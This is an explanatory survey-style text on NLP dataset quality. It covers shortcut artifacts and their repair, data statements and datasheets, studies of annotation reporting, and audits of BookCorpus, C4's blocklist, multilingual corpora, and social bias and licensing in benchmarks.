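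A low partial-input score is weak evidence too, because a dataset can still contain shortcuts that require both inputs. Feng and colleagues show this with a dataset in which they put a code letter in each premise (A, C or E) and each hypothesis (B, D or F). Each pair of letters determines the label, so A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral, and A with F means contradiction. Each letter appears equally often with all three labels, so one letter alone doesn't help predict the label, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without using the rest of the text.

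This problem also occurs naturally in SNLI. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one more word, the last noun of the premise, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples it had missed. For instance, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" together with the premise noun "camera" suggests contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

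### Repairing the data

Researchers tried several ways to remove the shortcuts. One was to have programs select the wrong answers instead of having people write them. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this method, called adversarial filtering, with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right answer was the real next caption, and a language model generated many more wrong answers than were needed. The builders split the data at random and trained classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced the generated endings that the classifiers easily identified. They repeated this with new splits until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling, and people removed any wrong endings that sounded realistic.

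People got 88% on SWAG, and the best models of the time got less than 60%, but BERT soon got over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT still got 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. SWAG's filter had removed the wrong endings that its own rather weak classifiers could detect, but BERT could detect more. Zellers and colleagues repeated the process with a better text generator and with BERT as the filter. On the new dataset, BERT got 47.3% and people got 95.6%. They concluded that benchmarks have to keep changing as models improve, an idea the Dynabench platform later adopted.

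A variant called AFLite deletes examples from an existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, give the procedure:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI), use it to turn the other examples into lists of numbers, and discard that part.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
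3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, and repeat until few examples score above a set threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

AFLite cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000, and the accuracy of the best model fell from 92% to 62%. Some of that drop is inevitable, since the method deletes examples that a similar model classifies easily. A separate test gives better evidence. It uses sentence pairs that share many words but where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. On the test's three kinds of pair, a model trained on the filtered data scored 94%, 46% and 39%, while one trained on all of SNLI scored 88%, 28% and 22%. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly worse on some other tests.

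Gururangan and colleagues had already noticed that deleting examples can create new clues. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed examples, and it becomes a clue that an example is not a contradiction. Some easy examples are also worth keeping, because a model that learns from them that a dog is an animal has learned something true about entailment.

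Contrast sets add edited examples to the test set and leave the original data unchanged. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. In one example, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Most clues in the wording stay the same, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer. Under the main measure, consistency, a model gets credit only if it is right on the original and on every edited version.

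Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets of edited examples for ten datasets. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, the score of a leading model fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on only 39% of the sets. A grammar parser that scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank was consistent on 17.3% of sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it had to decide which word the last phrase belongs to. People scored about as well on the edited examples in three of the four datasets where the researchers checked, and 6.8 points lower in the fourth, so the edits did not simply make the examples harder. Most of the edits took one to three minutes each. Like other tests of this kind, a contrast set can show that a model fails, but passing it doesn't prove that the model has the ability being tested.

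Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited examples for training as well. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per revision to edit a text so that a different label applied, without unnecessary changes. For film reviews, this meant turning a negative review into a positive one. For SNLI, workers rewrote the premise for a fixed hypothesis, or the hypothesis for a fixed premise. When the same hypothesis appears once with each label, a model cannot predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only model scored 69% on the original data but did little better than guessing after training on the combined data. The project cost $10,778, far more per example than the labels Snow bought.

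### VQA-CP, a repair with its own shortcut

The benchmark for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a photograph, was repaired twice. Models had learned to answer "2" to most questions beginning "how many" and "white" to those about colour, often making little use of the picture. The first repair paired each question with two similar photographs that called for different answers. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, thought this was insufficient because the training and test answers still followed similar patterns.

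They therefore grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In one version of the resulting benchmark, VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. A model that had memorised the usual answers would get such questions wrong. All the existing models they tried did much worse, and the winner of a 2016 competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

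New methods soon raised the scores. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that many of them exploited the way Agrawal's team had divided the data. If "yes" was the usual answer to some type of question in training, "no" was usually right in the test. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture and all but the first words of the question, and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got almost nothing right on other kinds of question, but it scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, compared with 73% and 31% for the best published methods in their comparison.

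Almost all the published methods had also used the test set to choose their settings, since VQA-CP had no official validation set. Hardt and Recht's reassuring results on reused test sets are weak evidence here, because they came from benchmarks whose training and test data resemble each other. When the test reverses the training pattern, tuning on it can lead a method to reverse its answers. Researchers checked that their methods still worked on ordinary data, but they first retrained them on a more balanced dataset, which hid the problem. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and leaving out the yes-or-no and number questions.

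### Partial input in current benchmarks

Benchmarks still have shortcuts, though BERT and the other models in these studies are long out of date. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave large language models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions and found them still surprisingly accurate. On two older benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the questions, so the choices alone can't explain their scores. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, some models, including GPT-5 Mini, did nearly as well with only the choices when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

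*Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a similar result for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA's makers had released a revised version with two choices per question. In a 2025 experiment, a small model trained and tested on those choices without the questions scored 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score without the questions on TruthfulQA does not necessarily mean a model used a shortcut, because factual knowledge can sometimes be enough to identify which of two statements is true.

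A model may also infer the missing question from the choices. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, checks for this by prompting the model to pick an answer and guess the question. It then uses a second prompt to have a model judge whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

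## Documentation standards from 2018 and what they changed

Geva and colleagues could test whether models learn their annotators' habits because they knew which worker had written each example. People who download a dataset usually know far less about it. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, point out that papers rarely described the people whose language a dataset contained, and seldom described annotators beyond calling them experts or crowd workers. In surveys of two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language of their data, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English.

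In 2018 two groups proposed standard forms for data documentation, a structured record of where a dataset came from, who made it, how they made it, and its intended use. Bender and Friedman designed the data statement for language data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form for any dataset used in machine learning.

### Data statements

Bender and Friedman took the idea for data statements from medicine and psychology, where researchers describe a study's participants so that readers can judge whether the results apply to other people. A data statement describes speakers (including writers) and annotators for the same reason.

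Data statements are mainly meant to address emergent bias, which arises when people use a system with a population it was not designed for. Bender and Friedman imagine a hospital in the American Midwest that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts the system. It works badly in Abuja because the component that identifies each tweet's language was trained on edited American and British text. That component classes many Nigerian tweets as "not English" and discards them before any further processing. With a data statement for the component, the staff in Abuja could have noticed the mismatch before installing the system.

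The full form has nine parts. The table shows eight of them, filled in for an invented dataset of 10,000 reader comments that a newspaper in the north of England pays people to label as abusive or not. The ninth part, "Other", is for anything else that matters.

| Part | Purpose | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Helps users work out which other texts the results might apply to | Comments from 2023 under football and politics stories. Readers had reported half of them; the rest are a random sample. |
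| Language variety | Dialects differ in ways that can make a system fail | British English (en-GB), with many northern expressions |
| Speaker demographic | Systems tend to work best for people like those in the training data | About 2,100 accounts. Subscribers are mostly white and over 45; no information on individual commenters. |
| Annotator demographic | People's backgrounds affect how they read a comment | Four retired newspaper moderators, three men and one woman, aged 58 to 70, all white native speakers |
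| Speech situation | People write differently for friends and for strangers | Public, unedited comments to strangers, often in reply to one another |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic affect vocabulary and structure | Short comments, mostly about referees, councillors and immigration |
| Recording quality | Poor equipment can distort speech data | Not applicable |
| Provenance appendix | Passes on the statements of any older datasets inside this one | None |

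Suppose a games company uses these comments to train a chat filter for teenage players. The filter scores well on the dataset's test set, which comes from the same newspaper, but the data statement gives a developer good reason to distrust that score. The commenters were addressing strangers, and four retired moderators decided what counted as abuse. Players often insult their friends as a joke, so the filter may well block harmless messages. Bender and Friedman don't require a perfect match between data and use, so the company could still use the comments, but it should test the filter on its own chat first and report the limitation.

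Bender and Friedman also wrote a data statement for a real dataset of about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian cooking show. The 16 expert annotators were chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, and 12 of them had Danish as their only native language. Almost nothing was known about the 1,065 crowd workers beyond where they lived. Bender and Friedman argue that recording such a gap is more informative than leaving the entry out.

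Papers that use an existing dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words and point to the full statement. Authors would therefore have to reconsider the data each time, even when the dataset is well known.

### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues took the term "datasheet" from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheets for datasets contain seven groups of questions that follow the stages of a dataset's life.

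The motivation questions cover why the creators made the dataset and who paid for it, so that users know about funding interests. In the composition section, creators describe the items, say whether the items are a representative sample, list known errors and state whether anyone could identify the people in the data. These answers help users judge whether the data suit their task and help protect privacy. The collection questions cover how and when the creators gathered the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people in the data knew and consented. The next questions cover cleaning and labelling, because processing can make data useless for some purposes. For example, nobody can study word order in texts reduced to word counts.

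In answering the questions on uses, creators name tasks for which people should not use the dataset, including those where it could lead to unfair treatment of some group. The distribution questions cover licences and other legal restrictions. In the last group, on maintenance, creators state who will correct errors and what will happen to old versions, so that they plan for this and users know whom to contact.

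Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

The two forms overlap, but a datasheet also has to cover photographs and sensor readings, so its questions are more general. For the newspaper's comments, a datasheet would record the moderators' pay, the licence and whether the commenters had consented, none of which the 2018 data statement requires. The datasheet could easily omit that the moderators were all around sixty or older, or that the commenters wrote in a northern dialect. Gebru and colleagues accept that language datasets may need such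 details and expect each field to adapt the questions.

### Getting researchers to use them

In one scenario, Bender and Friedman imagined that by 2022 "Data Statement" had become a standard heading in NLP papers. To make data statements easier to adopt, they and a colleague held a three-day online workshop in May 2020, which McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe in *Data Statements*. Thirty-eight practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets to document. In small groups, some participants interviewed others about their data, which drew out details the creators might not have thought to write down.

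The drafts revealed problems with the form. Curation rationale came first, so participants filled it with general introductions. People with translation data had only one place to describe two languages. Others used "recording quality" for problems unrelated to sound recording, such as scanning errors and dead links. The organisers revised the form and then compared it with datasheets to find further gaps. The second version has 15 parts, including new ones for limitations and ethical review, and comes with 63 pieces of advice. One is to decide at the start of a project what information to collect about people, since it may be impossible to get later.

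Datasheets spread further, and the paper proposing them had more than 1,000 citations by the time McMillan-Major and colleagues wrote. In 2021 and 2022 the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, recommended that authors submit a datasheet, a data statement or a shorter "nutrition label" with each dataset.

In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), NLP's main professional body, introduced a broader standard, the Responsible NLP Checklist, which prompts authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. It covers papers that use human annotation for any purpose, including those that publish no dataset. According to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the checklist first appeared at NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, and drew on one that NeurIPS had introduced a year earlier.

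### What papers report about annotation

Researchers have measured reporting by checking which details large numbers of papers include. An early study led by Stuart Geiger (2020) covered papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data. Among those with a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were and 55% gave their number. Only 11% released the data, and none reported what crowd workers earned. NLP did comparatively well, as the ACL's papers had the highest score of any publisher's. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to journal articles and conference papers from the life, physical and social sciences and the humanities. For some of its questions, "no information" was among the most common answers.

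Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 mentioned human annotation or validation. Only 18% of the papers with human annotators mentioned training them, and 52% reported inter-annotator agreement. When several annotators' labels had to be combined into one gold label, 46% of papers did not clearly explain how. Klie and colleagues rated overall quality management as excellent in about 25% of papers, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%.

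One researcher made all these ratings, though he went through the papers several times. A team that worked carefully but wrote little about it would get a low rating. The sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues think their figures are, if anything, too favourable.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues published the largest of these studies in June 2026. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the ACL's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation". They found 1,995 candidates, and 1,603 of these described human annotation that they could analyse. Since a paper may describe several annotation tasks with different workers and instructions, they counted tasks rather than papers, and found 2,667.

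A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. To check its work, twelve people annotated a separate set of 41 papers and settled their disagreements. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other before discussion (79.2%). Some of the disagreement arose because papers were too vague to classify consistently.

Authors usually say where they found their annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items were annotated (86.0%). They less often release usable guidelines (34.1%), report the annotators' proficiency in the language (24.0%), or say whether the annotators had any training (18.7%).

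Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The study's 86.5% for annotators' expertise includes every task the model classified as needing no special expertise, and without those tasks the figure is about 78%. The model's answers also matched the human answers less closely on guidelines (an alpha of 0.43) than on training (0.69). Klie and colleagues provide further support for the training figure, since they got almost the same result by reading a different sample of papers themselves. Their figure for guidelines was much higher, at 60%, but they accepted a description of the labels or a picture of the annotation screen, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues required enough detail to repeat the work.

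### Before and after the checklist

To see whether the ACL checklist made a difference, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each annotation task a score:

score = details reported / details that apply.

Ten details, including pay and the number of annotators, apply to every task. Others depend on the task. Agreement between annotators applies only if more than one person labels each item, and annotators' age and political orientation apply to tasks about subjective or social language, such as hate speech. If 14 details apply to a task and the paper reports seven, the task scores 0.5.

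They then used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. The model is

score = a + b·t + c·P + d·(t × P),

where t is time and P is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. If t counts years from 2022, b is the yearly improvement before the checklist, c is the jump when it arrived, and d is the change in the yearly improvement afterwards. Extending the earlier trend gives an estimate of what would have happened without the checklist.

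Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate gain.

This result doesn't prove that the checklist was useless. The estimate of what would have happened without it extends a trend from only four years, and there is no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. Improvement may have been about to slow anyway, for instance because authors had already begun to report the easiest details to supply. In that case, the checklist could have kept scores from levelling off sooner, and this test would not show it.

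The timing also makes the ACL checklist's effect hard to isolate. Authors who knew the 2021 NeurIPS checklist may have started reporting more before the ACL had its own, and scores for some kinds of study did rise sharply around then. This would make the earlier trend steeper and the ACL checklist look less effective. Conferences also adopted the ACL checklist at different times, while the ACL was changing its peer review system.

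An average can also hide changes in particular details. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, and the share with reported training rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. The share for which authors said whether annotators were paid rose from 37.5% to 63.3%, but the share for which they gave the number of annotators per item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. The gains don't prove that the checklist worked, since a steady rise that began in 2018 would also produce them.

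Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made conferences more alike. Among the three largest in the sample, EMNLP had high scores throughout, while the ACL's annual meeting and NAACL started lower and were at a similar level to EMNLP after 2022. But they had already been catching up before the checklist existed.

### Why model evaluations are worse documented

In about half of the tasks, people judged the output of a model, for example by rating the fluency of its translations. In every year of the study, papers gave fewer details about these tasks than about the annotation of new datasets. They more often left out where the annotators came from, what they earned, and how the researchers trained them and checked their work.

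Model evaluations became much more common after 2022, which could have lowered the average score and made the checklist look worse. But that can't be the whole explanation, because scores for new datasets levelled off at about the same time.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not test why the gap exists, but the incentives differ. The labels are the main product of a dataset paper, so reviewers have reason to examine how the team made them, and other researchers may use them for years. In a paper about a new model, the human ratings often fill a short passage near the end, and few people will use them again. Datasheets and the first data statements were also designed for datasets, so someone who asks three colleagues to compare two chatbots may not think of the answers as data that need documenting.

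Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suspect that some authors rate the outputs themselves and don't say so. Readers would want to know this, because the ratings are often the main evidence that the authors' model is better than its rivals.

### Whether documentation is worth the time

Researchers may object that documentation takes time and does not fix flawed data. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two or three hours once the information has been collected. Collecting it takes longer, particularly with a thousand crowd workers, and asking people about their backgrounds may require approval from an ethics board. Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets will always mean extra work and may expose a company to legal risk.

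The burden would also fall unevenly. Bender and Friedman imagine that the ACL makes data statements compulsory in 2028. In their scenario, the number of papers from under-represented regions soon falls because conferences reject them over missing or inadequate statements, and some researchers stop building datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman therefore recommend wide voluntary use and mentoring before any strict standard. Privacy is another reason for flexibility, since a detailed description of four annotators may be enough to identify them.

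Although documentation can't repair finished data, it can change what people collect in the future. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and they oppose automating the answers because the questions are meant to make creators think. If the invented newspaper had considered the entry on annotators in advance, it might have hired some younger people as well.

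Once a dataset is finished, a record of how it was made helps other people find its flaws. Geiger and colleagues recall a classifier that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with very high accuracy. Its makers had taken the criminals' pictures from police mugshots and the others from a professional networking site. Bergstrom and West pointed out that people rarely smile in mugshots, so the classifier was probably detecting smiles. They could make this argument because they knew where the photographs came from, not just how accurate the classifier was.

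Documentation only helps if people read it and act on it, and there is little evidence on how often they do. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karen Boyd in which datasheets helped engineers notice ethical problems in training data. But they still consider it an open question whether data statements and similar forms reduce bias or improve research.

When a dataset's creators don't document it, someone else may have to. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) contains a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that Google had used to train BERT three years earlier.

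## Audits of widely used text collections

Researchers audit a dataset by counting what is in files that other people already use. BookCorpus was widely used before anyone audited it thoroughly. A team from the University of Toronto and MIT had collected it around 2014 for a system that matched film dialogue with passages in the books the films were based on. They described it in one paragraph and six statistics, reporting 11,038 free books and about 985 million words. Developers later trained more than thirty language models on it, including BERT and OpenAI's GPT models.

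### BookCorpus

In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent worked through every question on the datasheet form for BookCorpus. By then the dataset's makers had stopped distributing it and told visitors to their website to collect their own copy from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. Bandy and Vincent got the original files through a security hole in the makers' website, which they reported.

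Bandy and Vincent compared the files and found at most 7,185 different books. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. The copies are in different genre folders, so the dataset's makers probably downloaded a book once for every genre that listed it. Bandy and Vincent also found 98 empty files, and 655 that were shorter than the makers' minimum of 20,000 words.

Many of the books carry copyright notices. A request that readers who have not bought the book buy their own copy appears 788 times, and a ban on redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes, appears 111 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing the dataset violated the terms of many books. Some authors had also stopped giving their work away. Of the 2,680 books that Bandy and Vincent could match to listings from 2021, 406 cost money.

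Courts have begun to treat training on books separately from copying them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A June 2025 ruling held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but courts have been less lenient about how developers got their copies. The copying is the awkward issue for BookCorpus, because its books were free to read but often came without permission to redistribute them.

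Romance novels made up 26% of the files, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords in 2021. Counting different books instead of files widens the gap. A folder can't hold two files with the same name, so the 2,880 files in the romance folder are all different books, about 40% of the 7,185 in the collection. Some of these novels contain sexually explicit scenes, which a model could imitate in quite different settings.

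The dataset's makers had published no corrections when Bandy and Vincent wrote. Other people had rebuilt the dataset from Smashwords, and a 2020 version with almost 18,000 books, which also contains duplicates, became part of The Pile, a large public training set. Bandy and Vincent can't be certain that Google trained BERT on exactly the files they found, and they did not test whether the duplicates made any model worse.

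### What C4 contains

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is more than a hundred times larger. Its makers filtered the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used the result to train the language model T5. They published their scripts, but running them cost thousands of dollars. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put downloadable copies and a search tool online, and tallied the sources of the text.

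The largest single source of text in C4 was, unexpectedly, Google's patent website, which contributed a good deal of text that software had produced or altered. The site machine-translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language. Others were scanned from old paper documents and contained spelling errors introduced by the scanning software.

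About half of the pages in a sample were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting location is only a rough guide to where the writers live, because many websites use data centres abroad.

Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for the test sets of well-known benchmarks, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A model that has seen the answers during training can recall them without doing the task. For XSum, a summarization benchmark, 15% of the reference summaries were in C4 word for word. About 15% of MultiNLI's premises and 14% of its hypotheses were also in C4, but without their labels, so a model could not simply recall the answers. These counts show that the text was available to models trained on C4, but not how much it raised their scores.

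### How a word list decides whose English counts

C4's makers wanted to keep out offensive language, and they used a blocklist to do it. Dodge and colleagues built one version of C4 without the blocklist, which makes its effect easy to isolate:

1. Software picks out the English pages in the crawl. This leaves 1.1 billion documents with 1.4 trillion tokens.
2. Other filters delete lines without closing punctuation, very short documents, placeholder text, duplicates and pages whose language is in doubt. This leaves 395 million documents with 198 billion tokens.
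3. A program compares each remaining document with a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".
4. If a listed word occurs even once, the program deletes the whole document. This leaves 365 million documents with 156 billion tokens.

The blocklist includes "sex" as well as slurs, so a single use of that word can remove a long article about health. The blocklist deleted 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. By these figures, deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving ones about 430, presumably because a longer text is more likely to include a listed word.

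The word list used to filter C4 was originally drawn up to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. Wrongly blocking a word there does little harm because the user can still type it, but in C4 it removes documents containing that word from the training data.

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

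They then tested whether the filter hit some identities harder than others, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and deleted) / (P(mentioned) × P(deleted)) ].

The PMI is zero if mentioning an identity is unrelated to deletion, and positive if documents that mention the identity are deleted more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientations, such as "gay" and "lesbian", had the highest values, above those for racial and ethnic groups. Pornographic pages also use these words, so the high values alone do not prove that the filter was wrong. The researchers therefore read a small sample of the deleted documents. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage.

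A program trained on 60 million tweets and census data estimated which group's English each document most resembled. The blocklist deleted 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those classed as White-aligned English. The program may misjudge ordinary web pages because it was trained on tweets, but such a large difference is hard to explain by that alone.

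Only 0.07% of documents in the finished C4 were classed as African American English. Based on the deletion rates, the share would have been only about 0.1% without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the dialect's share, but the dialect's scarcity must mostly have other causes, perhaps including the earlier filters for English.

Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists of this kind. Some later builders filter pages by their address instead of their words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes combining a list of 4.6 million blocked websites with a score for suspicious words in the address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list that schools use to control internet access. Such lists do not remove a hospital's page about sexual health. But the school list can also cover social networks, so a builder who applies it strictly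 may still lose much of the informal writing people post there.

### Corpora in the wrong language

For many smaller languages in multilingual datasets, nobody who spoke the language had looked at the data. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers who together knew roughly 70 languages. The volunteers examined five large multilingual datasets, reading up to 100 random lines for each language they covered, and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In datasets that pair sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations.

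Of 205 language collections, 15 had no correct sentences in the sample, and in 87, fewer than half the sentences were usable. The team asked volunteers to be forgiving, so the true quality may be lower. But the team deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages, so the figures don't describe a typical language in these datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Correct, averaged over languages | Correct, averaged over sentences |
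|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Translations from Common Crawl | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | Translations from selected websites | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | Translations from Wikipedia | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | Single-language text from Common Crawl | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | Single-language text from Common Crawl | 72% | 93% |

The average over sentences differs from the average over languages because a few languages supply most of the text. Suppose a dataset has 99 million perfect English sentences and one million useless Lingala ones. It is 99% correct averaged over sentences but 50% correct averaged over languages. Kreutzer and colleagues think this difference is one reason the problems had gone unnoticed. Builders had also tested their datasets mainly on large European languages.

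Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 is Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian is Twi, a language of Ghana, because the software that sorts pages by language misidentified it. In WikiMatrix, two-thirds of the sentence pairs were not translations of each other. One of the collected errors pairs an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as the Netherlands'. A translation system trained on such pairs may produce fluent sentences with the wrong facts.

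To check whether worse data was associated with worse translation, the researchers compared their quality ratings for 21 languages with the scores of a translation model trained partly on WikiMatrix and CCAligned. The translation scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with data quality, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of good sentences. These are correlations over few languages, but they are what one would expect if bad sentences added little to the model's performance.

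Many of these faults were easy to find. People who didn't know a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a CCAligned line was usable. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reading 100 sentences before releasing any dataset, and withholding collections with almost no text in the stated language. Pedro Ortiz Suarez, who had helped to build OSCAR, took part in the audit. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* presented a new version of OSCAR in 2022, built from whole documents instead of separate lines. The new version also used a newer crawl, so the two are hard to compare directly.

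### Who appears in the texts

Researchers have also audited datasets by counting the people in them. OntoNotes is a collection of annotated texts that developers use to train coreference systems, which identify phrases that refer to the same person or thing. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that more than 80% of the people in OntoNotes referred to with a gendered pronoun, such as "he" or "she", were male. References to men were also more than twice as likely to include a job title as references to women.

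To find out whether this affects systems, they wrote 3,160 test sentences about people in 40 occupations. The gender of the pronoun in each sentence is irrelevant to the right answer, but it matches the stereotype for the occupation in some sentences (a female nurse) and not in others. On the harder kind of sentence, the best published system scored 74.9 out of 100 when the pronoun matched the stereotype and 47.7 when it did not.

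Zhao and colleagues made a copy of OntoNotes with the men and women swapped and trained the system on both the original and the copy. They also replaced its representations of word meanings with less biased ones. The scores became 62.4 and 60.3. The average stayed at 61.3 because the system, which had been relying on the stereotype, lost as much on stereotypical sentences as it gained on the others. Its score on OntoNotes itself fell only from 67.2 to 66.5.

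Testing the original system only on OntoNotes would hardly have revealed the problem. When names were hidden, swapping the genders in those texts lowered the system's score by only half a point, probably because ordinary texts contain enough other clues.

Tests for bias need checking too. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typing errors in a bias test called Winogender, along with sentences that broke the test's own rules, and released a corrected version.

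Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, asked who makes the tests for current language models and who appears in them. They read the papers behind 30 benchmarks, chosen by citations and by how often developers of leading models used them. All but one benchmark were entirely in English, and only 12 papers specified the benchmark's language. People had annotated 29 of the benchmarks. The papers for 17 of these gave no information about the annotators' backgrounds, and no paper gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers.

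For 20 of the datasets, they matched the people and places in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Men clearly outnumbered women in the benchmarks based on Wikipedia, including DROP, which draws on history articles and summaries of American football games. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the locations were in the United States. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to tell.

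These counts show that the questions are skewed, but Kraft and colleagues, unlike Zhao and colleagues, did not test any models, so we can't tell from the counts whether models answer worse about women or Nigeria. The skew does make a benchmark a weaker check, because if very few questions concern African places, a model can get them all wrong and lose hardly any points. It is unknown whether the makers' backgrounds caused the skew, because so few papers described the people involved.

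### Licences and consent

A dataset's licence sets out what users may do with it, such as whether a company may train a product on it. Most users rely on the licence listed on the site where they download the data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, checked these listed licences for 1,858 datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models (train them further to follow instructions).

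In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected the licences shown for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and the directory Papers with Code. An annotator then searched for a licence that the creators had given to the data, not just to the software published with it. If there were several, the team applied the strictest conditions.

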